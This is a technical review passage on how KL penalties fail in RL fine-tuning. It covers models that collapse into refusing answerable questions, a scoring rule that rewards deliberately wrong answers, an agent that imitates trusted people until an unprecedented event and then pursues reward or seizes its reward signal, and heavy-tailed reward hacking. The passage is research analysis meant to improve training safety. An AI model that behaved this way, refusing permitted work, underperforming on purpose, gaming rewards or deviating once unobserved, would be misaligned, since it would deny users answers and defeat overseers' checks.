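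The adaptive controller's clip would have helped in such a run. With a target of 8 and no limit on the error, an estimate of −5,530 would multiply β by about −68, and a negative β rewards real drift. The clip reduces the change to a 2 per cent cut. But while the estimate stays negative, the controller keeps weakening the penalty on a policy that may already be far from the reference.

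## Models trained to abstain, and the vanishing pull of the KL penalty

The flat regions in verl come from clamps. A KL penalty can also lose its restoring gradient when the code has no clamp and computes the divergence correctly. This happens when training removes a behaviour the reference policy had. The clearest example is a language model that learns to refuse every question.

Language models often guess when they don't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that this is partly because most grading schemes score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. They propose penalising wrong answers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers train on such a rule. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and abstaining earns 0.

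If the model's answer to a question is correct with probability q, answering earns on average

m = q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is positive when q is above λ/(1 + λ), a threshold known as Chow's rule. With λ = 4.5, the threshold is about 0.82. Answering a question that the model gets right 90 per cent of the time earns an average of 0.45 points, and answering one that it gets right 20 per cent of the time loses an average of 3.4. An ideal agent answers the first and declines the second, but a model trained by policy gradient with a KL penalty can end up declining both.

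### The factor that both gradients share

Suppose the model answers with probability p = σ(v), where v is the log-odds of answering and σ is the logistic function. The expected reward is p × m, and its slope with respect to v is σ′(v) × m = p(1 − p) × m.

Now take the KL penalty on the same decision. If the reference policy answers with probability p₀ and log-odds v₀, the divergence is

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

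Its slope with respect to p is v − v₀. Since p changes with v at the rate σ′(v), the slope with respect to v is σ′(v)(v − v₀). With a penalty coefficient of β, the whole gradient is therefore

σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

In the part in brackets, the pull towards the reference grows as the policy moves away, as a designer would hope. But σ′(v) multiplies the whole expression and shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. The table shows this for a reference policy that answers 88 per cent of the time, with m = −1 and β = 0.01.

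| Probability of answering | σ′(v) | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.106 | −0.106 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.250 | +0.0050 |
| 10% | 0.090 | −0.090 | +0.0038 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.0099 | +0.00065 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | −0.0010 | +0.00009 |

From the second row to the last, the log-odds distance from the reference more than quadruples, but the KL pull becomes about 56 times weaker. The two forces would balance only at an answer probability below 10⁻⁴². In their own example with the same β, Che and colleagues put the balance point at about 10⁻¹³, and the time needed to reach it grows exponentially with 1/β. An entropy bonus, another common way to keep a policy's choices varied, has the same weakness because its gradient also contains σ′(v).

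Researchers already knew that the reward gradient could vanish in this way. The new result is that the KL penalty meant to stop the drift fades at the same time.

The KL penalty can even add to the pressure to refuse. Over a whole text, the penalty covers only what the model writes. If training has changed the content of the model's answers, each answer is penalized for that change, but refusing in the same words as before avoids that penalty. In Che and colleagues' simulations this effect was very small, but it could be larger if something else had already moved the answers far from the reference.

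### The cost of never answering

Setting p to 0 in the formula gives the KL divergence of a policy that never answers, ln(1/(1 − p₀)). For a reference that answers 88 per cent of the time, this is ln(1/0.12), or 2.12. With β at 0.01, the KL penalty for never answering is therefore about 0.02 points.

Whether total refusal is worth its KL penalty depends on how many points it saves. Suppose the model has a 90 per cent chance of being right on half the questions and a 20 per cent chance on the rest, and answers 88 per cent of each kind. It then loses about 1.3 points per question, so total refusal is better than the starting policy for any β below about 0.61. Che and colleagues calculate a lower break-even point, 0.116, for a model calibrated to a public leaderboard. It falls to 0.041 if the reference model answers 99.9 per cent of the time. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for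 β, so in most cases total refusal is still better than the starting policy, even with the penalty.

In this example, answering only the easier half of the questions would still be better than total refusal, earning about 0.22 points per question. But a learner that takes small steps may not reach that policy.

The penalty is finite because this KL divergence averages over the trained policy's outputs, and a policy that never answers adds no answers to that average. The KL divergence in the opposite direction averages over the reference's outputs, so it contains the term 0.88 × ln(0.88/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

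| Probability of answering | Usual KL | Opposite KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 2.11 | 5.71 |
| One in a million | 2.12 | 11.79 |

The slope of the opposite KL with respect to v is p − p₀, which approaches −0.88 instead of zero as p falls to zero. In the earlier example, with m = −1 and β = 0.01, the answer probability would stop falling at about 0.9 per cent. The model would still refuse nearly everything, but it would produce enough answers to keep learning from them. The k3 estimator in the loss gives this gradient, but verl's clamp would discard the rare answers that supply nearly all of the gradient.

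A penalty on the distance between the model's current and original weights also avoids the factor σ′(v). In simulations it restored near-ideal behaviour when the model distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but not when it did so poorly. Theorists sometimes substitute a weight penalty for the KL penalty because it is easier to analyse, but here that would make training with the KL penalty look safer than it is.

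### What a collapse requires

Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse, and in the class of models they analyse, removing any one of them prevents it.

The collapse occurs only if answering every question loses points on average. In the example above, the average answer loses about 1.5 points. With λ = 1, the average answer to the same questions would earn 0.1 points, and neither the theory nor the simulations show a collapse.

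The questions must also share a limited decision mechanism, which Che and colleagues call a bounded readout. In their model, the log-odds of answering are a shared constant plus a weight times a confidence signal between 0 and 1. Losses on hard questions lower the constant, which also lowers the odds of answering easy questions. The confidence signal can offset this only if its weight grows large, and the time this takes increases exponentially with the weight needed. If each question had its own log-odds, training would move easy questions towards being answered and hard ones towards being refused, as Chow's rule requires.

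In real networks, an update on one kind of input also moves decisions on another kind to a large extent. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) measured this before reinforcement learning in models that judge whether a program is correct or buggy. In a Qwen model, an update on correct programs moved the verdict on buggy programs 0.89 times as far as an update on buggy programs did. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio was 0.99. Judging programs is a different task from deciding whether to answer a question, but the same kind of sharing could make a model that learns to abstain on hard questions abstain on easy ones too.

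The last condition is that the model must be able to abstain during training. If it has to answer every time, it cannot stop producing the answers it learns from.

### A reward curve that looks like progress

When answers are rare, the log-odds fall at a rate of about p × |m|, so p falls at about p² × |m|. Therefore 1/p grows by |m| per unit of training time t, and p is roughly 1/(|m| × t). The mean reward is −p × |m|, or about −1/t.

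A developer watching the reward would see it rise quickly from −1.3, reach about −0.01 at t = 100 and continue towards zero. The reward of a model that was learning which questions to answer would look similar at first, but would then rise above zero. A reward that levels off just below zero while the model answers fewer and fewer questions is therefore a warning sign.

In the full model, Che and colleagues prove that, until the model begins to recover, the average loss is at most a constant divided by t and at least a constant divided by t(log t)². The KL coefficient, β, hardly affects the timing of the recovery. In a simulation with λ = 4.5, the time at which the reward finally crossed zero changed by only 3.2 per cent when β fell from 0.001 to 0.0001.

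The reward eventually crosses zero because the few remaining answers come increasingly from easy questions. In that simulation, this happened at about t = 11,500. A deployed model that always takes its more likely option would have kept refusing everything until some time after t = 30,000. With a better or a worse confidence signal, it was still refusing everything at t = 10 million. Training can eventually leave the flat region, but a run could easily end before it does.

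### How group normalisation changes the penalty

When answers are rare, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes the designer's choice of penalty.

Suppose a group of eight responses contains seven refusals and one wrong answer, with a penalty of 4.5. The mean reward is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65. It would get the same advantage with a penalty of 1 or 100, and a single correct answer would get +2.65. When a group of G responses contains one answer and the rest are refusals, the answer's advantage is always plus or minus √(G − 1). The effective penalty is therefore always 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 0.82 to 0.5.

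For example, if the model gets a question right 60 per cent of the time, each answer loses 1.2 points on average under the intended rule, so the model should refuse. When answers are rare, GRPO instead pushes it to answer, because correct answers outnumber wrong ones and the two count equally. When answers are common, most groups contain several, so the size of the penalty matters again and training pushes the model to refuse. For questions between the two thresholds, the answer rate settles somewhere around 1/G, where G is the group size.

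Che and colleagues checked this by training only a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen Qwen model. With penalties of 1, 4 and 9, the push was the same at every low answer rate they tested. The answer rate at which the penalty stopped mattering fell by a factor of 3.79 when the group size rose from 64 to 256, close to the predicted factor of 4.

Developers already use two variants of GRPO that change this result. Dr. GRPO skips the division, which keeps the intended penalty, although the model can still collapse. DAPO discards tied groups, which doesn't help. The model collapses in fewer training steps, but after the same number of generated responses. Discarding tied groups also weakens any KL penalty, because the penalty acts once per step and each step takes more responses to fill, about 125 times as many with groups of eight and an answer rate of 0.1 per cent.

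### The collapse in Qwen models

For the main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They built the training set so that answering everything would lose points. The model was right 15 to 35 per cent of the time on 80 per cent of the questions, and at least 90 per cent of the time on the rest. The threshold was 0.82. Each response had to start with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly from the model. They didn't divide by the standard deviation, which rules out group normalisation as the cause.

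The researchers tracked 500 of the easier held-out questions. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model still knew the answers. When the researchers forced it to respond 256 times to each question, it was right 94 to 97 per cent of the time on average. For 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, they had 95 per cent confidence that accuracy stayed above the threshold at every check. An answer with 95 per cent accuracy earns about 0.7 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

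A control run used the same questions, random numbers and KL penalty, but ignored the rewards on the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three repetitions, so the collapse came from losses on the hard questions. Rewards on the easy questions did little to prevent it, probably because the model was already almost certain to answer them. σ′(v) is also close to zero when the probability of answering is near 1, so those rewards produced almost no gradient.

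At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was exactly 0, compared with 108 at the same step in the control run. The gradient from the KL penalty on the decision was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the penalty had practically stopped acting on it, even though the collapsed policy was almost as far from the reference on this decision as it could get.

These measurements confirm that both gradients vanish. They don't show that a different penalty would have prevented the collapse, because Che and colleagues tried neither the opposite KL nor a weight penalty on a language model. The case for those alternatives rests on the mathematics and, for the weight penalty, on simulations.

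A single run of Qwen2.5-7B went differently. When offered the option to abstain, the model answered only 51 per cent of the questions it could answer, so it began less overconfident. Its median probability of answering the easy questions still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, ending at a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. In the matching control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

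The recovery fits the prediction that the flat region is temporary, but it was incomplete. The mean shows that the model still refused some questions it could answer. A developer who had stopped at step 6,000 would have had a model that refused nearly everything. There was only one run, so the timing may not be typical.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose a fix that takes abstention out of training. The model answers every question and also reports its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. After training, the developer sets a threshold, such as 0.82, and withholds any answer whose reported confidence is lower.

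The reported confidence c earns a Brier score of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is q, the slope of the expected score in c is 2(q − c). This slope pulls c towards q, and its size depends only on how far apart they are. No factor like σ′(v) can shrink it to zero, because the model reports a confidence every time.

If developers use the Brier score alone, a model can score higher by deliberately answering wrongly. A model that answers correctly with probability q and honestly reports that confidence scores 1 − q + q² on average, which is 0.84 when q is 20 per cent. If it deliberately gave a wrong answer and reported zero confidence, it would score 1. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correct answers with a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, the honest attempt scores 1.24 on average and the deliberate failure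 still scores 1.

The next table compares the two approaches in simulations with λ = 4.5, at t = 10,000. Coverage is the share of questions the deployed model answers. The rows differ in how well the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

| Confidence signal | Ideal coverage | Trained to abstain | Trained to report confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
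| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, training with reported confidence raised coverage from 47 per cent to between 78 and 81 per cent over three runs. Accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and the mean squared error of the confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single 7B run ended with 98 per cent coverage, 94 per cent accuracy and an error of 0.05.

In these runs, a small linear function computed confidence from the model's internal state. The method has not been tested on models that state their confidence in words. The readout was also a weak point, since the 1.5B model began with 47 per cent coverage on questions it answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

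One simulation shows how easily a cap can undo the repair. Che and colleagues clipped the Brier score so that it stayed constant for any reported confidence below the deployment threshold of 0.75, where the model withholds its answers. Suppose the model reports 0.9 for a question it gets right 30 per cent of the time. Training lowers the report until it reaches 0.75, and then the gradient disappears. In the simulation, the reported confidence ended at 0.7499. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original, overconfident reports, it settled just above 0.75, and the model answered questions it should have declined.

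Clipping did not improve the deployed model at any penalty strength tested. Under the clipped rule, an honest report still gets the highest possible score, but so do dishonest reports below the threshold. The gain-free version of min(2x, 10) has the same fault.

### Evidence from other models and milder penalties

Che and colleagues used one family of models, a training set designed to meet their first condition, and a special token for refusing. They acknowledge that refusals in ordinary text might behave differently. Two other studies fill part of this gap.

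Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the school-level problems of GSM8K and let it give "I don't know" as its final answer. Before training, it was right on 70 per cent of the problems it answered. They ran 100 training steps at each of several penalties, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed to make answering worthwhile | Runs | Held-out problems refused |
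|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

With the highest penalty, the model refused even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The collapse therefore doesn't depend on a special token or an artificial mixture of questions.

The theory assumes a fixed model, but in the run with a penalty of 2.9 the model improved enough to change the outcome. Answering lost points at the start, so the first condition held, but within 40 steps the model's accuracy on the problems it answered rose above 75 per cent. That made answering worthwhile, and the model kept doing it. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving at a task and giving it up. With the penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached 77 to 80 per cent before the model stopped answering, well short of the 90 per cent needed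 to make answering worthwhile.

Developers have also reported success with a penalty of 1, which seems to contradict the theory. *TruthRL* (2025) trained models with GRPO on scores of +1, 0 and −1. Refusals became more common on one group of questions and less common on another, as expected if the models were learning where their knowledge ends. Che and colleagues reply that with λ = 1 the threshold is only 0.5, so many training sets may not meet their first condition, especially if the model can look up documents. Group normalisation also does no harm at this setting, because the designed and effective penalties are equal.

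However, a penalty of 1 is not always safe. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same scores on questions people had typed into Google, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon refused everything and stopped learning, a failure they call the "abstention trap". Larger batches avoided total collapse. The table gives their main results as percentages of questions.

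| Model and training | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama, scores of +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen, scores of +1, 0 and −1 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

Before training, both models were wrong more often than right, so answering every question would have lost points even with a penalty of 1. After training with the fixed scores, Qwen answered about half as many questions correctly as before. But neither model in the table collapsed completely, and both ended with a positive average score.

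KARL keeps abstention as an action but changes when it is rewarded. If any of the eight responses to a question is correct, refusing gets the same score as a wrong answer. If none is correct, refusing earns 1. For the first half of training, half the questions instead give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so that the model explores which questions it can answer before it learns to refuse. KARL produces more correct answers than the fixed scores do, but also more wrong ones. Under the original rule of +1, 0 and −1, it scores slightly better for Llama and worse for Qwen, so whether it is an improvement depends on how heavily a developer weighs errors.

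The same problem occurred in reverse in one of its tests. When every question in the first half used the simpler reward, Llama stopped refusing altogether. The second half rewarded refusals on questions Llama couldn't answer, but it never refused, so the reward had no refusals to reinforce.

Gao and colleagues didn't measure the gradient of their KL penalty, so their runs confirm the collapse in a second model family but not the explanation for it. They attribute the collapse to the many groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, in which refusing always gets a positive advantage. That is compatible with Che and colleagues' account, because those groups push the model towards refusing and the fading KL penalty fails to oppose this. Developers can check for the main risk before training by making the model answer every question and comparing its accuracy with λ/(1 + λ). During training,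 they can track how often it answers questions it is known to get right.

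## Large deviations at a small KL cost

A model that refuses every question incurs only a small KL penalty, because the reference policy already refuses some of them. Even an exact, unclipped penalty can be small for behaviour that the designers would never accept. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows this for an agent whose reference policy imitates trusted people. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows it for rewards that are occasionally wrong by an enormous amount.

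### An imitation of trusted people

Developers can't compute the probability that a trusted person would take a given action, so they train a model to predict what such people do and use it as the reference policy. This training keeps the KL divergence from the people to the reference policy small, and the KL penalty keeps the divergence from the agent to the reference policy small, but neither limits the divergence from the agent to the people.

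Suppose the people never delete a backup, and the imitation deletes one with probability 1 in 1,000. The divergence from the people to the imitation is only 0.001. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do. KL divergence therefore violates the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third.

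Even an agent that always deletes the backup has a divergence of only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the imitation. (A *nat* is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

### After an event that has never happened before

Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*. It considers every program that could be producing the people's actions and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. It then adjusts these weights by how well each program predicts the data.

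Suppose program H has perfectly predicted the people being imitated so far. Program H′ does the same as H until some event first happens, such as every satellite going offline, and from then on it maximises the agent's reward. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, H′ starts with about a millionth of H's weight. Earlier data can't change that ratio, because both programs make the same predictions until the event. When the event happens, the imitator still assigns reward maximisation a probability of about one in a million.

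An agent that switches to reward maximisation at that point adds a total KL divergence of about ln(2^20), or 13.9 nats, over the rest of its life. The total stays this small because the imitator's predictions depend on the agent's past actions. After a few reward-maximising actions, the imitator assigns high probability to more of them, so later ones add almost nothing. If it instead assigned a probability of 1 per cent to each of 1,000 actions, regardless of earlier ones, the total would be about 4,600 nats.

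The theorem covers any computable goal U and any event E that happens for the first time. Choose any value v below the best that the agent could expect to achieve. Some policy then does better than v, and its lifetime KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ)

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and ξ is the probability the model gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements.

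The proof changes H to H′ in every program at once. Each modified program is at most Δ bits longer than the original, where Δ is the sum above, so together the modified programs hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E happens. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximising policy gives it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's, so it is at most Δ bits.

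The term K(v × ξ) gives the search a target that determines when it stops. The term does not have to be large, because we can choose v to make the product a round number.

### Why more data hardly helps

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. But reaching a new time step is itself an unprecedented event, and some very late time steps, such as 10^100, have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of elapsed time. They point to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

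An agent that plans ahead could copy the imitator with no KL penalty, wait for a simple unprecedented event, and then change its behavior. Tests before the event would not detect this plan, because the agent would act exactly as the imitator does.

This strategy requires an agent that can find a high-reward policy and loses little by waiting. It is dangerous only if very high reward comes with bad outcomes. Cohen and colleagues think it often would, because an agent might get the most reward by seizing control of its own reward signal. Real networks are not Solomonoff inductors, but Cohen and colleagues treat the ideal as a model of very careful, open-minded reasoning. They argue that a failure in the ideal case should worry developers whose systems are moving toward it.

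The bound is also loose for small KL limits. A limit of 20 nats is about 29 bits, too few to describe a goal, an event and a search procedure in any ordinary programming language. If the description took a kilobyte, the bound would be about 5,700 nats, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent could switch within a strict limit of 20. A penalty is a weaker barrier than a limit. With a coefficient of 0.001, 5,700 nats would mean a one-time penalty of 5.7 points, which an agent that gained a point at every later step would recover in six steps.

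### Total variation distance

A limit on a bounded measure of distance constrains the agent less well than a limit on KL divergence. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, so it can never exceed 1. Suppose the trusted people choose A 90 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent and C never, and the flawed reward ranks C highest. If the total variation distance from the people's policy is limited to 0.05, the agent can choose C 5 per cent of the time. Any finite limit on the agent's KL divergence from that policy would rule out C completely.

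Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a total variation limit, the best-scoring policy makes an action more likely only if that action is optimal for the flawed reward. This holds even when the reference policy perfectly imitates the trusted people.

Total variation also saturates, at 1, when developers use it as a penalty. The penalty for switching completely to C equals the penalty coefficient, however strange C is, so the agent switches whenever its gain exceeds the coefficient. DRPO has a similar weakness with rare tokens.

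### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and they trained only the teacher with reinforcement learning. After each student reply, a small model, DistilBERT, rated how positive it sounded from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

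They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but could not find a workable size. Small penalties had too little effect once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, and penalties large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They then built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each, and short turns let more replies fit into an episode. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the teacher could not force the student to stay silent or change the spacing, but it still used almost its whole budget to move towards silence.

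Much of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, as the theory predicts. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the episodes but kept the same total KL budget, silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The average divergence per token had halved, so a developer who tracked only that average would have thought the policy had moved closer to the base model.

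For each pair of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose which was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The percentages show how often it chose each side.

| Comparison | Better | More complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model v. 10-nat agent | 84.7% v. 15.3% | 71.0% v. 29.0% |
| Base model v. 20-nat agent | 88.7% v. 11.3% | 96.0% v. 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 82.3% v. 17.7% | 85.7% v. 14.3% |

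With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the human text than from the base model that imitates it.

The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify a simple habit that an imitator has not ruled out, with little KL divergence from the imitator. It doesn't test the waiting strategy, because the agent moved towards silence from the start and the task included no unprecedented event. Silence was also simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, whereas the theorem relies on reward maximisation being simple to describe. The evidence comes from six runs. Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh that had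 learned to earn much less reward. In the conference version, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still describe current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. That judgement dates from July 2025 and may not hold for later agents.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of programs that remain plausible given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those programs assigns it. Suppose one plausible program gives A, B and C probabilities of 70, 30 and 0 per cent, and another gives them 60, 30 and 10. The lowest values are 60, 30 and 0, which add up to 90 per cent. With the remaining 10 per cent probability, the policy asks a person what to do.

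If the set includes the program that truly describes the people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the people never take, so an agent with a finite divergence can't take that action. Developers can make the set as likely as they want to include the true program by keeping less plausible programs, but the imitator then requests help more often.

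Requests for help become rarer with time. The proof shows that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum, but this still allows many requests. If the probability fell as 1/√t, the imitator would ask for help about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

Nobody has found a practical way to compute this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the plausible set, but they hesitate to recommend using it where a catastrophe could happen, because the ensemble might miss an important possibility.

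*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a related algorithm that developers can run. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability each model assigns to it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them. With three models, s = 2 and values of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01, it accepts about 6 per cent of the time. It abstains if it accepts nothing in R rounds. The risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and the developer need not know which models those are. However, the algorithm often abstains when the models assign very different probabilities to the same text, which may happen even with harmless language models.

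Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study agents that can make mistakes they cannot undo in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They prove that an agent can learn to perform well by asking a mentor and applying the answers to similar situations. Over time, the agent's average shortfall in reward and average number of questions per step both tend to zero.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous errors

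The result from Kwa and colleagues doesn't require a planning agent or an imitator. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose the reference policy produces an answer that the grader overrates by t points with probability 1/t². If an agent raises that probability to 10/t, its average reward rises by about 10 points, whatever t is. The KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly p × ln(p/q), where p is the new probability and q the old one. The last column shows the divergence needed for the same gain if the reference probability has a light tail, e^(−t).

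| Size of error, t | Reference probability | Agent's probability | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. If the true value has a light tail, its average under these policies approaches the reference policy's level as the divergence approaches zero. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" means that optimisation achieved nothing of value. If the true value is also heavy-tailed, the result could be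 far worse than the reference policy, according to the post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*.

The post distinguishes this failure from a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it has a good chance of seizing control. The policy in the table produces its extreme answers at random and doesn't need to be aware of its situation, whereas the agent in Cohen and colleagues' result can choose when to deviate.

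The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. In the second row, the reference policy produces the overrated answer once in a trillion samples, so ordinary training would almost certainly never encounter it. A reader of the post objected that if such answers appeared often enough to change the policy, developers could easily spot their extreme rewards. The authors agreed and now describe detection as "difficult" rather than "impossible". They remain concerned about future training methods that people cannot inspect as easily.

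Kwa and colleagues also think the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, which could still raise the true value. They expect worse results when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. The policy can then raise its proxy reward by making its errors more extreme and keep the divergence fixed by giving up some quality. Once errors supply most of the proxy reward, losing that quality hardly lowers it. This argument rests on a toy model and has not been proven in general.

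### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous.

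Random samples provide little evidence about extreme scores, so they also searched for texts that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found received 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by only 0.026 points. With the same divergence, a policy could always answer from the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own answers. A stronger search might still find worse errors.

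Light tails guarantee a good result only if the error is independent of the true value. If it is, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), however, found that true reward eventually falls as optimisation continues. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and value explains the difference.

They give an example in which the true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The grader's errors have a standard deviation of 2, but it makes them only on answers whose true value lies between −1 and 1. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from overrated mediocre answers, so selecting for ever higher scores stops improving the true value. (They give its limit as 0, but it is 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors.)

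Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that value and error are independent in two cases. When value and error are jointly normal and value varies more, selecting for a higher proxy score keeps raising the true value. In the other case, value has a light tail, error has a heavy tail, and large errors tend to occur on low-value answers. Selecting for a higher proxy score then pushes the true value towards zero, its minimum. In one setting of their model, answers with a proxy score above 20 have an average true value of about 0.003, compared with 1 for all answers.

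### Penalties that grow faster than KL

The post suggests capping how much more likely the policy can make any action. With a 1,000-fold cap, the probability of the million-point error in the table could rise from 1 in a trillion to at most 1 in a billion, which would add only 0.001 points to the average reward. The cap helps because it restricts the policy itself and leaves the penalty uncapped. The post also suggests bounding the reward.

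Another option is the *chi-squared divergence*, which adds up p²/q over all outcomes and subtracts 1. In the heavy-tailed example it is about 100 in every row, so larger errors no longer reduce the divergence needed to achieve the gain. But if the reference probability were 1/t^1.5, the chi-squared divergence would also shrink towards zero as t grew.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this penalty when training on a fixed set of human preferences. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies it to the situations an agent reaches as well as to its actions. Including situations matters in a simulation of insulin treatment, where small changes in dosing can add up to very different glucose levels. Across five environments, penalising changes in the situations reached consistently worked better than penalising changes in actions alone, and chi-squared often did better than KL. *Robust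 Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* assumes a known correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy.

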